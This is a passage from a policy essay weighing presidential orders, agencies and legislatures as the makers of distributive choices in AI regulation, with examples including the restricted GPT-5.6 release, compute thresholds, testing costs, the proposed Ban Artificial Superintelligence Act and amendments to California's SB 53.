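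OpenAI got different treatment. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, and it said this shouldn't become the long-term default. After more government tests, OpenAI scheduled a general release for 9 July. A White House official then said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decided for themselves when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

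Selecting those 20 companies was a small distributive choice, much like handing out fishing permits. For almost two weeks, they had a tool their competitors couldn't buy. The government could have selected them by lottery or by published criteria, such as giving priority to companies that protect hospitals and power grids from hackers.

Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* (2025) describes a style of government in which presidents regulate the economy directly, using powers from the constitution or from broad old statutes. Judges review a president's decisions less strictly than an agency's, and the president doesn't have to follow the law that makes agencies publish drafts and accept comments. Meyer and Sitaraman think the result is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules, and they don't accept that winning a national election makes up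 for this. They point out that the president alone "decides which outside interest groups to consult" (quoted in a Jotwell review) and which parts of the public to favour.

The letter to Anthropic came from a department, so it doesn't quite fit their definition, but the effect was much the same because export law exempts such decisions from most of the usual procedures and court review. An elected president's administration made the choice, which satisfies step 1 as worded, but nobody had to defend it in a debate, bargain with the people who would lose or put the terms to a vote. The reasons for preferring a legislature, such as consent and compensation, don't support a decision officials make by private letter.

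Defenders of presidential power have a fair point about speed, because waiting for Congress would be reckless if a model could produce a cyberweapon. But Congress could authorise emergency orders in advance and require officials to publish their reasons within a few days, prove the danger to a judge and treat similar models alike. In its statement, Anthropic asks for a "statutory process" of roughly this kind.

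### Dividing the work

A legislature could decide which developers a law covers, how much risk is acceptable, who pays for the tests and what compensation the losers get. An agency could then choose the test methods and judge individual models. Legislators would then vote on most of the large distributive choices, while specialists handled the routine technical work.

Congress decided who would pay the FCC's telephone charge and who would benefit from it, but set no rate. Between 2000 and 2025 the charge rose from about 6 per cent to more than 35 per cent of the telephone revenue it applied to, largely because that revenue shrank, and Congress never voted for the higher rate. An AI law that made developers pay for testing would also need a ceiling, such as 0.1 per cent of revenue, which would be $10 million a year for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

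Compute thresholds need to be adjustable between votes because algorithms keep improving. A law could let the agency lower the threshold to a tenth of the original number and require a new vote for any change beyond that. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, the agency would reach the limit after about 15 months. A legislature that can't agree on a bill every year or two would need to allow a wider range or guarantee a yes-or-no vote, like the one Congress used for closing military bases.

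Congress can't copy the EU's procedure because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house can't cancel an executive decision by itself. Both houses have to pass a resolution to overturn an agency's rule, and the president can veto that resolution. A president who controls the agency will rarely help Congress overrule it. Congress could instead require its approval before the largest changes take effect, but a hostile minority could then keep an old threshold in place for years.

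Test methods also affect who pays. Suppose an agency replaces an automated test that costs $100,000 with 10,000 hours of work by biologists at $200 an hour. The new test costs $2 million, which is negligible for Google but a tenth of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The extra expense may be justified if the new test finds dangers that the automated one misses. The law could require the agency to publish a test's cost to developers of different sizes before adopting it, and to send the decision back to legislators if the cost to small developers exceeded a set limit. The law could also use general taxes to cover half of a small developer's testing costs. Only the legislature could create this subsidy, though the agency would calculate the amount.

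### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The law would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

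Congress would thus set the acceptable level of risk from superintelligence at zero, whereas most frontier laws leave acceptable risk vague. It would also choose the penalties. The ban would apply equally to open and closed developers, and to rich and poor ones, although the companies closest to superintelligence would lose most. The summary includes no compensation for them or their customers, perhaps because the sponsors think nobody has a right to build a machine that could overthrow the government.

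A new cabinet-level agency would decide much of the rest. The best current models already outperform most people at many cognitive tasks, so how officials interpret "a broad range" could determine whether products that millions of people use were legal. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from other models. A board of experts would advise it, but the president would choose the agency's head and could dismiss them at any time.

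The agency would also control when a general pause on advanced AI development ended. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules. If the pause cost developers a combined $1 billion a week, a six-month delay in setting the rules would cost them $26 billion. A president could shorten the pause by having the agency publish weak rules quickly, or prolong it by letting the agency work slowly.

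Sanders had handled this differently in March, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a broad AI safety law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress would keep the decision, but a minority of senators could make the moratorium permanent by blocking every later bill. Companies that already had large data centres might not mind, since their competitors couldn't build any. If the moratorium instead had a fixed end date, its supporters would have to win a vote to extend it.

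### The costs of waiting for a legislature

Legislatures are slow and sometimes never decide. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the industry's warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Trump said that month that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Meyer and Sitaraman list deadlock in Congress and stricter court limits on agencies among the reasons presidential regulation has grown. Opposing delegation to agencies in order to strengthen Congress may therefore lead to more presidential regulation instead, such as private letters from the Commerce Department.

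Lobbying also affects legislatures, as it did with SB 53. In July 2025 a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly. By September the threshold was $500 million, and the bill no longer included independent audits from 2030 or the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. The later analysis says legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". A developer with revenue of $300 million escaped the heaviest duties, and the public lost the audits. But voters can find out when each change happened and who voted for the bill, while they have no similar record of how 90 days became 30 in Trump's order.

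Legislators who can't agree may settle for words such as "reasonable" and leave others to work out the meaning. In the United States this increasingly falls to judges, because federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. A vague AI law could therefore let unelected judges who serve for life decide how much danger is acceptable. Specific wording avoids this, but it goes out of date sooner.

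Even careful legislation leaves some losers without a vote. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models they had helped to build, though many of them lived and paid taxes in the United States. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron of France had to look for a way to regain access through the G7's proposed trusted partners. Congress could give people like these a right to notice and a hearing, and could let them keep using a model while officials examined a minor fault. But its members would not lose these people's votes by refusing, and they would hear far more often from American companies that wanted the same access.
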